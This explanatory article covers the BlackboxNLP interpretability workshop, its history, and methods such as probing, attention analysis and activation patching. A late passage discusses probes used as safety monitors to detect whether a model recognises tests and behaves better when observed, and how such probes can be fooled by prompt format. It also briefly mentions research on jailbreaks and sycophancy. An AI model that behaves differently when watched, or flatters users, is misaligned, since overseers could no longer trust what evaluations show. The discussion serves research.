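# BlackboxNLP: the annual workshop on interpreting neural networks for language

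## What BlackboxNLP is, who runs it and how it works

BlackboxNLP is a yearly research workshop on the inner workings of neural networks that process language. Its full name is the Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP. NLP is natural language processing, the building and study of computer systems that handle human language. The workshop usually lasts one day and runs alongside a much larger conference, almost always EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing). Three university researchers started it in 2018, and academics still run it. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, publishes its proceedings.

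### Why "black box"

The phrase "black box" is slightly misleading, because anyone with a copy of a network can print out every number in it. The difficulty is knowing what the numbers are for. A programmer writes ordinary software line by line and can point to the line that handles plurals. A neural network's numbers come from training, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's outputs but doesn't label what they do.

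A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around or before them. After "The keys to the cabinet", it should predict "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys". A model that gets this right may have learned something like the grammatical rule, or it may have learned a simpler habit, such as agreeing with the first noun, which will fail on other sentences. One correct prediction is consistent with both, so researchers either test many more sentences or look inside the model.

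Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states. A researcher can train a probe, a small second model that early papers often call a "diagnostic classifier", to guess from the activations at "cabinet" whether the subject was singular or plural. If the probe guesses well, the activations contain that information, though the network may never use it. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also have attention, which sets how much each word's representation draws on each of the other words. A researcher can check whether an attention head, one unit of this mechanism, draws on "keys" when the verb is due. The most direct test is an intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation while the model runs, for example by pushing it from plural towards singular, and sees whether the prediction changes to "is".

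The paper that won the best paper award at the first workshop combined a probe with an intervention to study this problem. Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to read the subject's number from the hidden states of an English language model, and worked out when and where the information appeared. They then used the probes' mistakes to adjust the hidden states so that the probes were more likely to be right. This improved the language model's own predictions, according to Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, their report on the workshop.

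### The first workshop

Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała, both of Tilburg University, and Tal Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University, organised that first workshop at EMNLP in October 2018. Neural networks had made language systems more accurate over the previous few years, and the three thought that understanding had paid the price. They wanted to gather people who were trying to look inside, and to borrow from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. They received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people attending EMNLP signed up. (Signing up is not the same as sitting in the room, so 600 is best read as a measure of interest.)

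In their report Alishahi and colleagues picked out four dominant themes:

- Changing a network's input systematically and measuring what happens to its performance, often with datasets built for the purpose. Søgaard and colleagues removed punctuation, for instance, and found that neural parsers, which work out a sentence's grammatical structure, suffered more than the previous generation of parsers did.
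- Testing whether a person can recover interpretable knowledge from a network's intermediate representations, usually with probes. The agreement study above belongs here.
- Modifying the network's design so that its internal state or its output is easier to explain. Hao and colleagues studied networks with an external stack, a simple memory whose use a researcher can plot. When the rest of the network was an LSTM, a type with a capable memory of its own, it left the stack underused.
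- Examining networks on simplified or formal languages. Two teams used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket needs its partner. Their networks managed short strings and did badly on strings longer than those in training.

Much of the programme was clearly linguistics. Jumelet and Hupkes tested whether a language model had learned where the word "any" may appear (English allows "I did not eat any cookies" but not "I ate any cookies"). Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks on verb agreement in Basque and got much lower accuracy than earlier studies had reported for English. The organisers liked the range of work but were less satisfied with the standards of proof, since the field had no agreed way to evaluate its methods of analysis.

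### Nine editions

EMNLP has hosted the workshop every year except 2019, when it was held at ACL's annual conference in Florence. dblp's *BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* confirms this for the first six editions. The paper counts below come from the organisers' report for 2018 and, for later years, from their prefaces to BlackboxNLP (2020), BlackboxNLP (2023) and BlackboxNLP (2025). The names for 2022 and 2024 are those of the proceedings editors, as given in BlackboxNLP (2022) and in Belinkov, Kim and colleagues (2024), *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop*.

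| Year | Host | Place | Organisers | Paper numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP | Brussels | Alishahi, Chrupała, Linzen | 75 submissions |
| 2019 | ACL | Florence | Belinkov, Chrupała and others | – |
| 2020 | EMNLP | Online | Alishahi, Belinkov, Chrupała, Hupkes, Pinter, Sajjad | 31 archival papers, 9 abstracts |
| 2021 | EMNLP | Punta Cana | Belinkov and others | – |
| 2022 | EMNLP | Abu Dhabi and online | Bastings, Belinkov, Elazar, Hupkes, Saphra, Wiegreffe | – |
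| 2023 | EMNLP | Singapore | Belinkov, Hao, Jumelet, Kim, McCarthy, Mohebbi | 29 full papers, 17 abstracts |
| 2024 | EMNLP | Miami | Belinkov, Chen, Jumelet, Kim, Mohebbi, Mueller | – |
| 2025 | EMNLP | Suzhou | Arad, Belinkov, Chen, Kim, Mohebbi, Mueller, Sarti | 99 submissions; 28 full papers, 26 abstracts, 3 shared-task papers |
| 2026 | EMNLP | Budapest (scheduled) | Arad, Belinkov, Chen, Feldhus, Mohebbi, Mueller, Sarti, Tutek | – |

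The ACL Anthology, the society's free online archive, supplies some of the missing figures. Its page for *BlackboxNLP* lists 29 papers for 2019, 44 for 2021, 38 for 2022 and 36 for 2024. These totals are slightly high. The archive lists 30 for 2023, where the organisers counted 29, and the extra item is presumably the front matter.

In the years for which the organisers' own figures exist, the number of full papers barely changed (31, 29, then 28), while the number of abstracts rose from 9 to 17 to 26. The workshop has therefore grown since 2020 mainly by accepting more short, unpublished or already published work, which matters when judging a "BlackboxNLP paper" as evidence.

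### Papers and abstracts

An archival paper reports finished, original work in up to eight pages plus references. It goes through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Accepted papers appear in the proceedings and cannot be published elsewhere. An extended abstract runs to two pages and may describe work in progress or work already published at another venue. Its selection does not depend on double-blind review, and it does not appear in the proceedings.

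Both kinds are usually presented as posters in the same room, with a few given as talks. Someone who hears that a result "was at BlackboxNLP" therefore can't tell how closely anyone checked it. The quickest way to find out is to look for it in the Anthology. In 2025 the organisers accepted 57 of 99 submissions, but they combined all kinds in those totals, so the acceptance rate for archival papers can't be calculated from them.

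The submission rules have changed over the years. In 2020, according to that year's website, authors could send the same paper to the workshop and the main conference, and the workshop automatically received the conference's reviews. By 2025 the organisers no longer allowed this for EMNLP, though according to that year's site they still accepted papers also submitted to other venues that permitted it. Since at least 2022 authors have been able to submit papers with reviews from ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that several conferences share. Under the 2022 call, the workshop's own reviewers would assess all other papers. The 2026 organisers added a third format, six-page papers that repeat earlier studies.

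The workshop usually follows a conventional one-day format. In 2025, in Suzhou, it had two invited talks, three paper talks, two poster sessions and a panel. The exception was 2020, when the pandemic moved the workshop online. The organisers spread the programme over three blocks and planned to run every talk and poster session twice so that people in any time zone could attend.

### The organisers

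Yonatan Belinkov, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, joined the organising team for the second edition of BlackboxNLP and has been on it for every edition since, eight in a row counting 2026. No one else has helped to organise nearly as many. People sometimes describe Belinkov as a founder, but Belinkov was not one of the three organisers in 2018. Of those three, Chrupała helped to organise the first three editions and Alishahi the first and third, and none of the founders is among the organisers or editors from 2022 onwards.

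The workshop's continuity depends heavily on Belinkov, because the other organisers change every two or three years. New organisers tend to be people who already come to the workshop. According to the 2023 BlackboxNLP website, Jaap Jumelet, an organiser in 2023 and 2024, presented a first research paper at the 2018 workshop and had presented at every one since. Sophie Hao, an organiser in 2023, had presented at the first three. The two new organisers for 2026, Martin Tutek and Nils Feldhus, both had papers in the 2025 proceedings. Several organisers were doctoral students while they held the role. The team has grown from three people to eight, almost all with university posts, although AI companies do a good deal of the research in this field.

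### From linguistics to mechanisms

In 2020, the workshop's third year, its subject gained its own track at ACL, the field's main conference. ACL had 3,429 submissions that year, more than twice as many as two years earlier, and sorted them into 25 tracks. The track for the interpretation and analysis of models was one of four new ones. The programme chairs explained in ACL's *The 58th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020) that they added it because, as people push for better performance, "understanding behaviors of state-of-the-art models becomes critical". They did not credit the workshop, but Alishahi, Chrupała and Belinkov were three of the track's eight area chairs, and a fourth, Yoav Goldberg, had been an invited speaker at the first BlackboxNLP. The workshop probably helped to show that there was demand for the track. The new track also gave researchers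 a more prestigious place to send the strongest analysis papers.

The workshop's subject matter also changed. The invited speakers in 2020 included Roger Levy, who spoke on testing language models with methods inspired by psycholinguistics, and Idan Blank, who spoke on what brains and language systems can reveal about each other. By 2023 the organisers were asking for work on mechanistic interpretability. In the narrow sense, the term means explaining a network through the causal mechanisms inside it, but it is also the name of a research community that developed largely apart from the BlackboxNLP community. One of that year's invited talks, by Antoine Bosselut, was titled "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning", and the day ended with an hour-long panel on the subject.

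In the 2024 BlackboxNLP call, the organisers listed mechanistic interpretability among older topics. These included studies that feed a network carefully chosen sentences to infer what it has learned about language, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. For 2025, the organisers dropped both of these topics, moved mechanistic interpretability to the top of the list, and added work on steering (changing a model's internals or inputs to push its output in a chosen direction) and on how large language models reason, what they memorise and why they fail.

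The titles of accepted papers changed in the same direction, and they are better evidence than a call for papers, which shows only what organisers hope to receive. Eight of the 32 titles in the 2020 BlackboxNLP proceedings name BERT or a variant of it. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018, and researchers could easily examine its internals. In 2025, 13 of the 28 full papers have large language models in the title. That year's programme also covered two subjects that hardly anyone would have brought to the workshop in 2018. One paper was on the mechanisms behind jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), and three abstracts were on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear.

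Linguistic research has continued at the workshop, however. The 2025 proceedings include papers on phrases that begin with "with", on Chinese classifiers (the small words that Chinese puts between a number and a noun) and on ambiguous plurals. The 2026 call still lists formal languages, decoding from internal representations and the linguistic properties of word representations, alongside steering and reasoning, and adds an item on turning interpretability findings into practical solutions. The workshop has widened its scope rather than replaced its earlier topics, although its main focus has clearly shifted.

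The organisers scheduled that ninth edition for 28 or 29 October 2026 in Budapest, with a special track for repeating established results.

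## Evidence from testing behaviour and reading internal states

Most of the early papers either tested a network's behaviour or read its internal states. Both methods need fairly few resources and produce numbers that are easy to overinterpret.

### Sentences that expose a shortcut

A standard test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works in training usually works in the test too. To tell whether a model has learned grammar or a shortcut, researchers write sentences on which the two give different answers. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), presented at the first workshop, combined nine English tasks into one benchmark. It also included a diagnostic set of 1,100 hand-made examples, each tagged with the phenomena it covers, such as double negation.

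Four of the nine tasks test natural language inference. In the largest of the four, MNLI, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Models trained on MNLI tend to pick up shortcuts, and a harder test called HANS targets three of them:

- Lexical overlap: the premise implies anything made from its own words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" would then imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".
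- Subsequence: the premise implies any unbroken stretch of itself. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise implies any complete clause or phrase inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, which appeared at the 2020 workshop, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied how much a result on such a test depends on luck. They trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, each time starting from the same pretrained BERT and using the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top differed.

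On ordinary MNLI sentences, the 100 copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS sentences that swap subject and object, as in the doctor and lawyer example, they scored from 0% to 66.2%. The average was 19%, while random guessing would give 50%. Across all the sentences where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, scores ranged from 5% to 55%.

All 100 copies relied on the shortcut, to degrees that varied by chance, so the differences between them don't show that some had learned the grammar and others hadn't. Even the best were only modestly better than chance, and all of them failed on some constructions. For example, given "The student was stopped by the doctor", no copy scored above 4% at rejecting hypotheses like "The student stopped the doctor". Still, researchers who each tested a single copy could have reported very different accuracies on subject-object swaps, and they could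 not have detected this variation from the standard score.

The experiment covers one model and one training set, and McCoy and colleagues did not repeat BERT's pretraining, which they suspected would widen the spread. It also can't show what differs inside the copies. Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that did relatively well on HANS and those that failed badly sit in separate basins of the loss landscape, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). Roughly, this means that gradually changing the weights from one kind of copy to the other makes the network worse along the way. The behavioural difference therefore corresponds to something in the weights, though the finding doesn't identify what.

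### Reading the number of a subject

In *Under the Hood*, the first workshop's best paper, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) looked for the cause of a known behaviour, verb agreement, in an LSTM language model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained and tested for it. The test has 41 natural sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, plus 369 "nonce" versions that keep the grammar but swap in random words, so the model can't rely on meaning. The model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 78.1% of the natural sentences and 70.7% of the nonce ones.

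To locate the information, they first ran the model on 1,000 sentences, recorded its activations at every word, and labelled each recording "singular" or "plural" according to the main verb. They then trained a separate probe on each of ten internal components. The probe on the second layer's memory cell worked best. Averaged over positions in the sentence, it was right 91% of the time when the model went on to choose the correct verb, and 65% when it didn't.

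Next they traced the errors through the sentence, training a new probe for each word position and testing it at all the others. The probes did worse on sentences that the model got wrong, and this began at the subject itself, before the most obvious source of error, the attractor. An attractor is a noun of the opposite number that stands between subject and verb, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". After the attractor, the probes fell below chance on those sentences. The probes trained at the subject also worked badly on the words that followed, which suggests that the network stores number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb.

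In the last step, the intervention, Giulianelli and colleagues paused the model just after the subject and compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer. They calculated a small change to the activations that would bring the prediction closer to that answer, applied it, and resumed the model's processing. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonce ones, with little effect on the model's predictions for other words.

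These percentages are less solid than they look. The first rise is only from 32 to 35 correct out of 41 natural sentences. The rise for nonce sentences, from 261 to 279 out of 369, is firmer. The nudge also requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't repair a model in ordinary use. But it does support the causal claim that a change to the activations that the probe classifies as "plural" affects which verb the model rates as more likely several words later, and so that the model uses at least some of what the probe found.

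A probe without an intervention can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds. In the Basque agreement study at the same workshop, *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), probes could recover much of the information needed for the right word ending even when the network produced the wrong one.

### When the probe does the learning

A more basic doubt is whether a high probe score shows anything about the network at all. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, raised it almost by accident. Their contribution takes up three pages of the first workshop's proceedings, and a longer version, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), has the full results. They wanted to compare training tasks, and found that networks learn more syntax from predicting words than from translating. As a baseline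 they included an LSTM with random weights that had never seen any training data. Its hidden states did surprisingly well when probes used them to label each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on):

| What the tagger uses | Accuracy with all the tagged training data | Accuracy with 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained language model | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8% | 74.5% |
| Each word's most common tag | 89.9% | 81.8% |

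Even an untrained network turns each word into a fixed pattern of numbers and mixes in the patterns of the words around it, so a hidden state carries the identities of several words. A probe trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. The probe can therefore learn the parts of speech itself, even though the network has learned nothing about them.

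Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Because the trained networks' hidden states reveal less about word identity but still yield better tagging, their advantage in tagging can't come from memorised words alone. With 1% of the data, which leaves the probe little to memorise, that advantage grows from about 3 points to about 20. Alishahi and colleagues took the finding as a reason for caution about every successful probe.

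In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect such results. They show that, given enough random features, a linear probe (one that only takes a weighted sum of the activations) can recover almost any smooth property of the input. In their simulation, about 100 random units were enough for a nearly perfect reading. They suggest also predicting the activations from the property, to measure how much of the variation in the activations it accounts for. It accounted for up to 99% in a trained network and about 20% in a random one, although a probe predicting the property from the activations could not tell the two networks apart. The real models they tested process images, so the results don't show how language models would score.

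Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the reply that became standard. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about English can help with this control task, so a probe that does well on it must be memorising words. Their measure of a good probe is then a subtraction:

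selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied it to ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A larger probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but memorised much more. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

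The same subtraction reveals a difference between trained and untrained networks that is barely visible in the raw scores. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. The two probes were therefore probably reaching similar scores in different ways.

Simple probes can miss information, because a network may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Hewitt and Liang found some evidence of this themselves. When the task was to identify which word each word depends on grammatically, larger probes were more accurate even after they had tuned all the probes for selectivity. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also notes.

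The control task has also been criticised. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection is that a control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Otherwise, the probe would do equally well on the control task with any representation. This seems right, since a probe can only memorise words that the hidden state lets it identify. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations and needs more care across different networks. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, presents control tasks as the answer to the problem.

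Showing that the model uses the information a probe detects still requires an intervention, such as the nudge at the subject. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find where a feature lies in the activations, removed the feature and measured the change in the model's performance. Later methods do not use a probe.

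### What attention shows

Attention seems to avoid these problems, because its weights are already part of the model and can be read without training a probe. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, a paper from the second workshop, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 attention heads in the smaller English version of BERT. For each word, they treated the other word that a head weighted most heavily as that head's "prediction", and checked it against the grammatical relations that linguists had marked in newspaper text. They compared the heads with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

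| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun ("the" → "cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive to noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject to verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The first three rows are striking because nobody had taught BERT any grammar. The other rows are weaker evidence. Each row gives the best of 144 heads, so a small margin over the baseline means little. No single head handles syntax in general.

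To measure how much syntax the attention heads capture together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on all the attention weights plus a standard set of word vectors. In 77% of cases, it correctly identified the word that a given word depends on. The same probe scored 30% when most of BERT's weights were random, so the trained model outperformed the untrained one by a wide margin, unlike in Zhang and Bowman's experiment. However, the word vectors contributed a lot. A probe using attention alone scored 61%, barely above the 58% for one that used word vectors and the distances between words but no attention.

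Clark and colleagues also found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to a separator, a marker with no meaning that BERT's input format places after each text. They estimated that changing this attention would hardly alter the output, which is a problem for anyone who treats attention as a measure of importance. They suspect that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply.

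By 2020, researchers were disputing whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace had shown that one can often replace the weights with completely different ones and get the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention could still be an explanation, and proposed tests for when it is. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, a position paper at the third workshop, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that both sides had skipped the simpler question of why a developer who wants to know which input words mattered for a prediction wouldn't use a method designed to find out.

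Such methods, called saliency methods, measure how the output depends on each input word. The simplest, occlusion, blanks out "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet", runs the model again and measures how far the probability of "are" falls. Others use gradients, which estimate the effect of small changes to every word in one backward pass through the network. Both kinds cover the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along it, where the representation at "cabinet" may already contain information from "keys". Researchers had even been judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova say that in that case they might as well use the gradients.

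For that purpose their argument is hard to rebut, though they openly acknowledge that saliency has weaknesses. Blanking out a word creates an input unlike anything in training, so the output may change for that reason alone. Some saliency methods have also proved unreliable. And scores for individual words reveal little about why the model combined those words as it did.

There is still a reasonable case for studying attention. Much of the evidence against it came from simple text classifiers built on LSTMs, in which even random attention weights do little harm. Evenly spread weights badly damage translation, so the findings may not carry over. More importantly, Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT had learned, and a head that reliably links objects to verbs is informative about that even if a particular prediction doesn't depend on it. Bastings and Filippova accept this as a legitimate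 goal. There is also some evidence that such heads matter. Voita and colleagues found that they could remove many heads from translation models without much loss, and that the important ones left over tended to have a recognisable function. Showing this again required changing the model, because attention maps alone would not have provided the evidence.

### Surface text and newer models

The old worry about probes has returned, because researchers now probe much larger models for properties less clearly defined than singular and plural, and the label can often be guessed from the wording of the examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) concerns probes that sort questions by the kind of thinking they require. A classifier that saw only the words of each question reached 73%, where chance is 16.7%. The probes did better than such text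 classifiers could explain, but most of the task could evidently be solved from vocabulary. Careful design of the examples helps, but *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which describes datasets built to prevent this problem, acknowledges that subtle patterns may remain.

Leaks matter most when people want to use a probe as a safety monitor. For example, a probe might be used to detect whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, since a model that can might behave better when tested. But test questions tend to share a recognisable layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes an experiment that rewrote prompts into different formats to separate layout from context. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The results suggest that the probes may be responding to the layout, so a high score could give false confidence.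 The study used only linear probes, which could miss a subtler representation of "this is a test".

Other probes have passed a similar check. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports probes that use a model's hidden states to identify which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three parts of the label right 60.45% of the time, while classifiers that used only the text did so between 35.91% and 38.64% of the time. Surface text therefore explains the accuracy of some probes but not others, and accuracy alone doesn't show which kind a probe is. Both tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026.

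## Evidence from intervening on a model, and the meeting with mechanistic interpretability

An intervention can show that a network uses the information stored in an activation, which a probe can't do. The researcher overwrites the activation while the model runs and makes no other change. If the output changes, something later in the network depends on the overwritten activation. Networks are well suited to controlled experiments like this because a researcher can run the same sentence twice with exactly one difference.

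Giulianelli and colleagues intervened on a model's activations in 2018, but they needed a probe to determine which way to change them. Activation patching, which has since become a standard method, needs no probe because it replaces an activation with the value that the same part of the network takes on a different input.

### One patch, worked by hand

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A good model continues with "Mary". Swapping the names gives a second prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John". The procedure is then as follows (the numbers are invented):

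1. Run the first prompt and note how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". Say the gap is 3 points.
2. Run the swapped prompt and save its activations. The gap is now about −3, because the model prefers "John".
3. Run the first prompt again, but at one attention head, at the word "to", paste in the activation saved from the swapped prompt. Let the rest of the network carry on from there.
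4. Measure the gap again. If it has fallen from 3 to 1, that head's output matters a good deal to the choice of name. If it is still 3, this swap made no difference.
5. Do the same for the other heads and the other words.

The parts that matter, with the connections between them, form a candidate circuit, meaning a subset of the network that produces a particular behaviour.

A patch transfers only what differs between the two prompts. In both prompts above, the repeated name is the second of the two people introduced. A head that registers "the second name is the repeated one" would give the same output in both, so patching it would have no effect even if the model relied on it heavily. Changing only the giver ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to") would reveal that head's role. A null result can also mean that another part of the network supplies the same information.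 A positive result shows that an activation matters, but to determine what it represents, the researcher needs a hypothesis that predicts the result of each swap.

### Testing BERT for a logical rule

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) had such a hypothesis in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. Flowers are plants, so "holding flowers" implies "holding plants". The word "not" reverses this: "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers". A short algorithm gets every such case right by working out which of the two words is more general, storing the answer, and flipping it if the sentence contains "not".

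They built 2,678 sentence pairs of this kind, 1,202 of them with "not". A BERT model trained on a standard inference dataset scored 94.4% on the pairs without "not" and 2.2% on the pairs with it, so it was almost always ignoring the negation. After extra training on negated pairs, it scored 90.0% on new negated pairs whose key words had not appeared in that training.

To find out whether BERT was now following the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues first tried probes at 36 places in the network. The probes recovered the relation between the two words with high selectivity at 34 of those places, so they did little to narrow down where BERT uses the relation.

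So they swapped activations between pairs. One such swap replaces the activation at "flowers" in the pair "not holding plants" and "not holding flowers" with the activation from a pair that goes from "pugs" to "dogs", where the relation runs the other way. If BERT stores the relation there and then applies "not", its answer should flip from "implies" to "doesn't imply". An activation from a pair with the same relation should leave the answer unchanged.

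Testing all 36 places fully would have taken too much computation, so they used a sample to choose the most promising one, the third layer at the changed word in the second sentence. There they ran a swap for every pair of examples, about 7 million in all, and searched for groups in which every swap between members gave the result the algorithm predicts. The four largest groups they report had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If swaps randomised the answer, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be less than one hundred-millionth.

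Those four groups cover 245 examples, about 9% of the dataset, so the "partially" in the title is accurate. The largest group uses only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words. The odds against chance are also less strong than they appear, because the calculation treats every swap as an independent coin toss, and swaps that share an example are surely related. However, the search was quick and covered only one place in the network, so larger groups may exist. BERT probably follows something like the rule for certain families of words, which is a weaker conclusion than the 90% score suggests.

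### An Othello board inside a network

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), presented at the 2023 workshop, reported a much cleaner result in a much simpler setting, the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs trapped in a line between their own. Li and colleagues had trained a small transformer on lists of moves, only to predict legal next moves and with no information about the board's structure. Their paper *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly.

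Nanda and colleagues used the same network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty, from the viewpoint of the player about to move, rather than black, white or empty.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The network predicts moves for both sides, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Getting from "mine" to "black" means combining the label with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't perform that flip. The earlier linear probes had failed because of the choice of labels. (The untrained baseline is less helpful here. It scored at most 37%, which is strangely low, since always guessing each square's likeliest state gets 61.8%.)

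The probe also gave them a direction in the activations for each label. To turn one of "your" discs into "mine", they added the "mine" direction at every layer and checked whether the network's top predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the unedited network averaged 2.72 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edit cut this to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusts the activations step by step using a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12. Erasing a disc resulted in an average of 0.02 errors.

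This is strong evidence that the network uses the board to choose moves, though not that it always needs to. If it always needed the board, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the reverse from about the thirtieth move, halfway through the game. Yet editing the board still worked in the end game, with 0.11 errors. They suspect that the network also has a simpler method for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. An intervention on the board can miss such a method.

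In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, so the finding doesn't depend on one network.

### A cheaper estimate of a patch

Activation patching needs a fresh run of the model for every part it tests. The cost climbs quickly when researchers test edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, a paper at the 2024 workshop, estimated all the patches at once with a formula that Neel Nanda had proposed:

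estimated change in L = (e_swapped − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

Here L is the measured quantity, such as the gap between "Mary" and "John", and e is the activation on one edge. The derivative ∂L/∂e, taken on the original prompt, is how fast L changes as the activation changes. If the gap falls by 0.4 for each unit of activation, and the swapped prompt raises the activation by 5 units, the estimate is −2. An edge carries many numbers, so the full estimate is the sum of the results for each one.

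One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. A network with 10,000 edges therefore needs three passes for each pair of prompts instead of about 10,000.

Syed and colleagues ranked edges by the size of this estimate, kept the top ones as the circuit, and compared the result with circuits that other researchers had worked out for three tasks, including the one with Mary and John. They also tested ACDC, an automated method that removes edges one at a time using real patches. The estimate matched the known circuits better on two tasks, and a version of ACDC did better on the third. The signs of the estimates also showed that swapping some edges lowered the score for the correct name, as expected, while swapping others raised it, because those edges come from heads that reduce the correct name's score.

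On the task that used the smallest model, the correlation between the estimates and the effects of real patches was surprisingly weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to overstate the effects by about a factor of two. The formula assumes that the slope stays constant from one activation to the other, but it flattened off on the edges with the worst estimates.

A poor approximation to patching can beat a method built on patching, perhaps partly because ranking edges requires only a roughly correct order. The result may also partly reflect how the methods were scored, which was by agreement with circuits found by people. Syed and colleagues point out that these circuits are imperfect, so agreeing with one is not the same as matching the model. They sensibly advise using the estimate to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

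The formula also fails completely where the slope is zero. That rules out one popular measure, the divergence between the patched model's predictions and its original ones, because this divergence is at its minimum before any patching. Later work has tried to repair the approximation. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a version that averages the slope along the path between the two activations (integrated gradients) to improve faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed circuit matches what the model does. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes.

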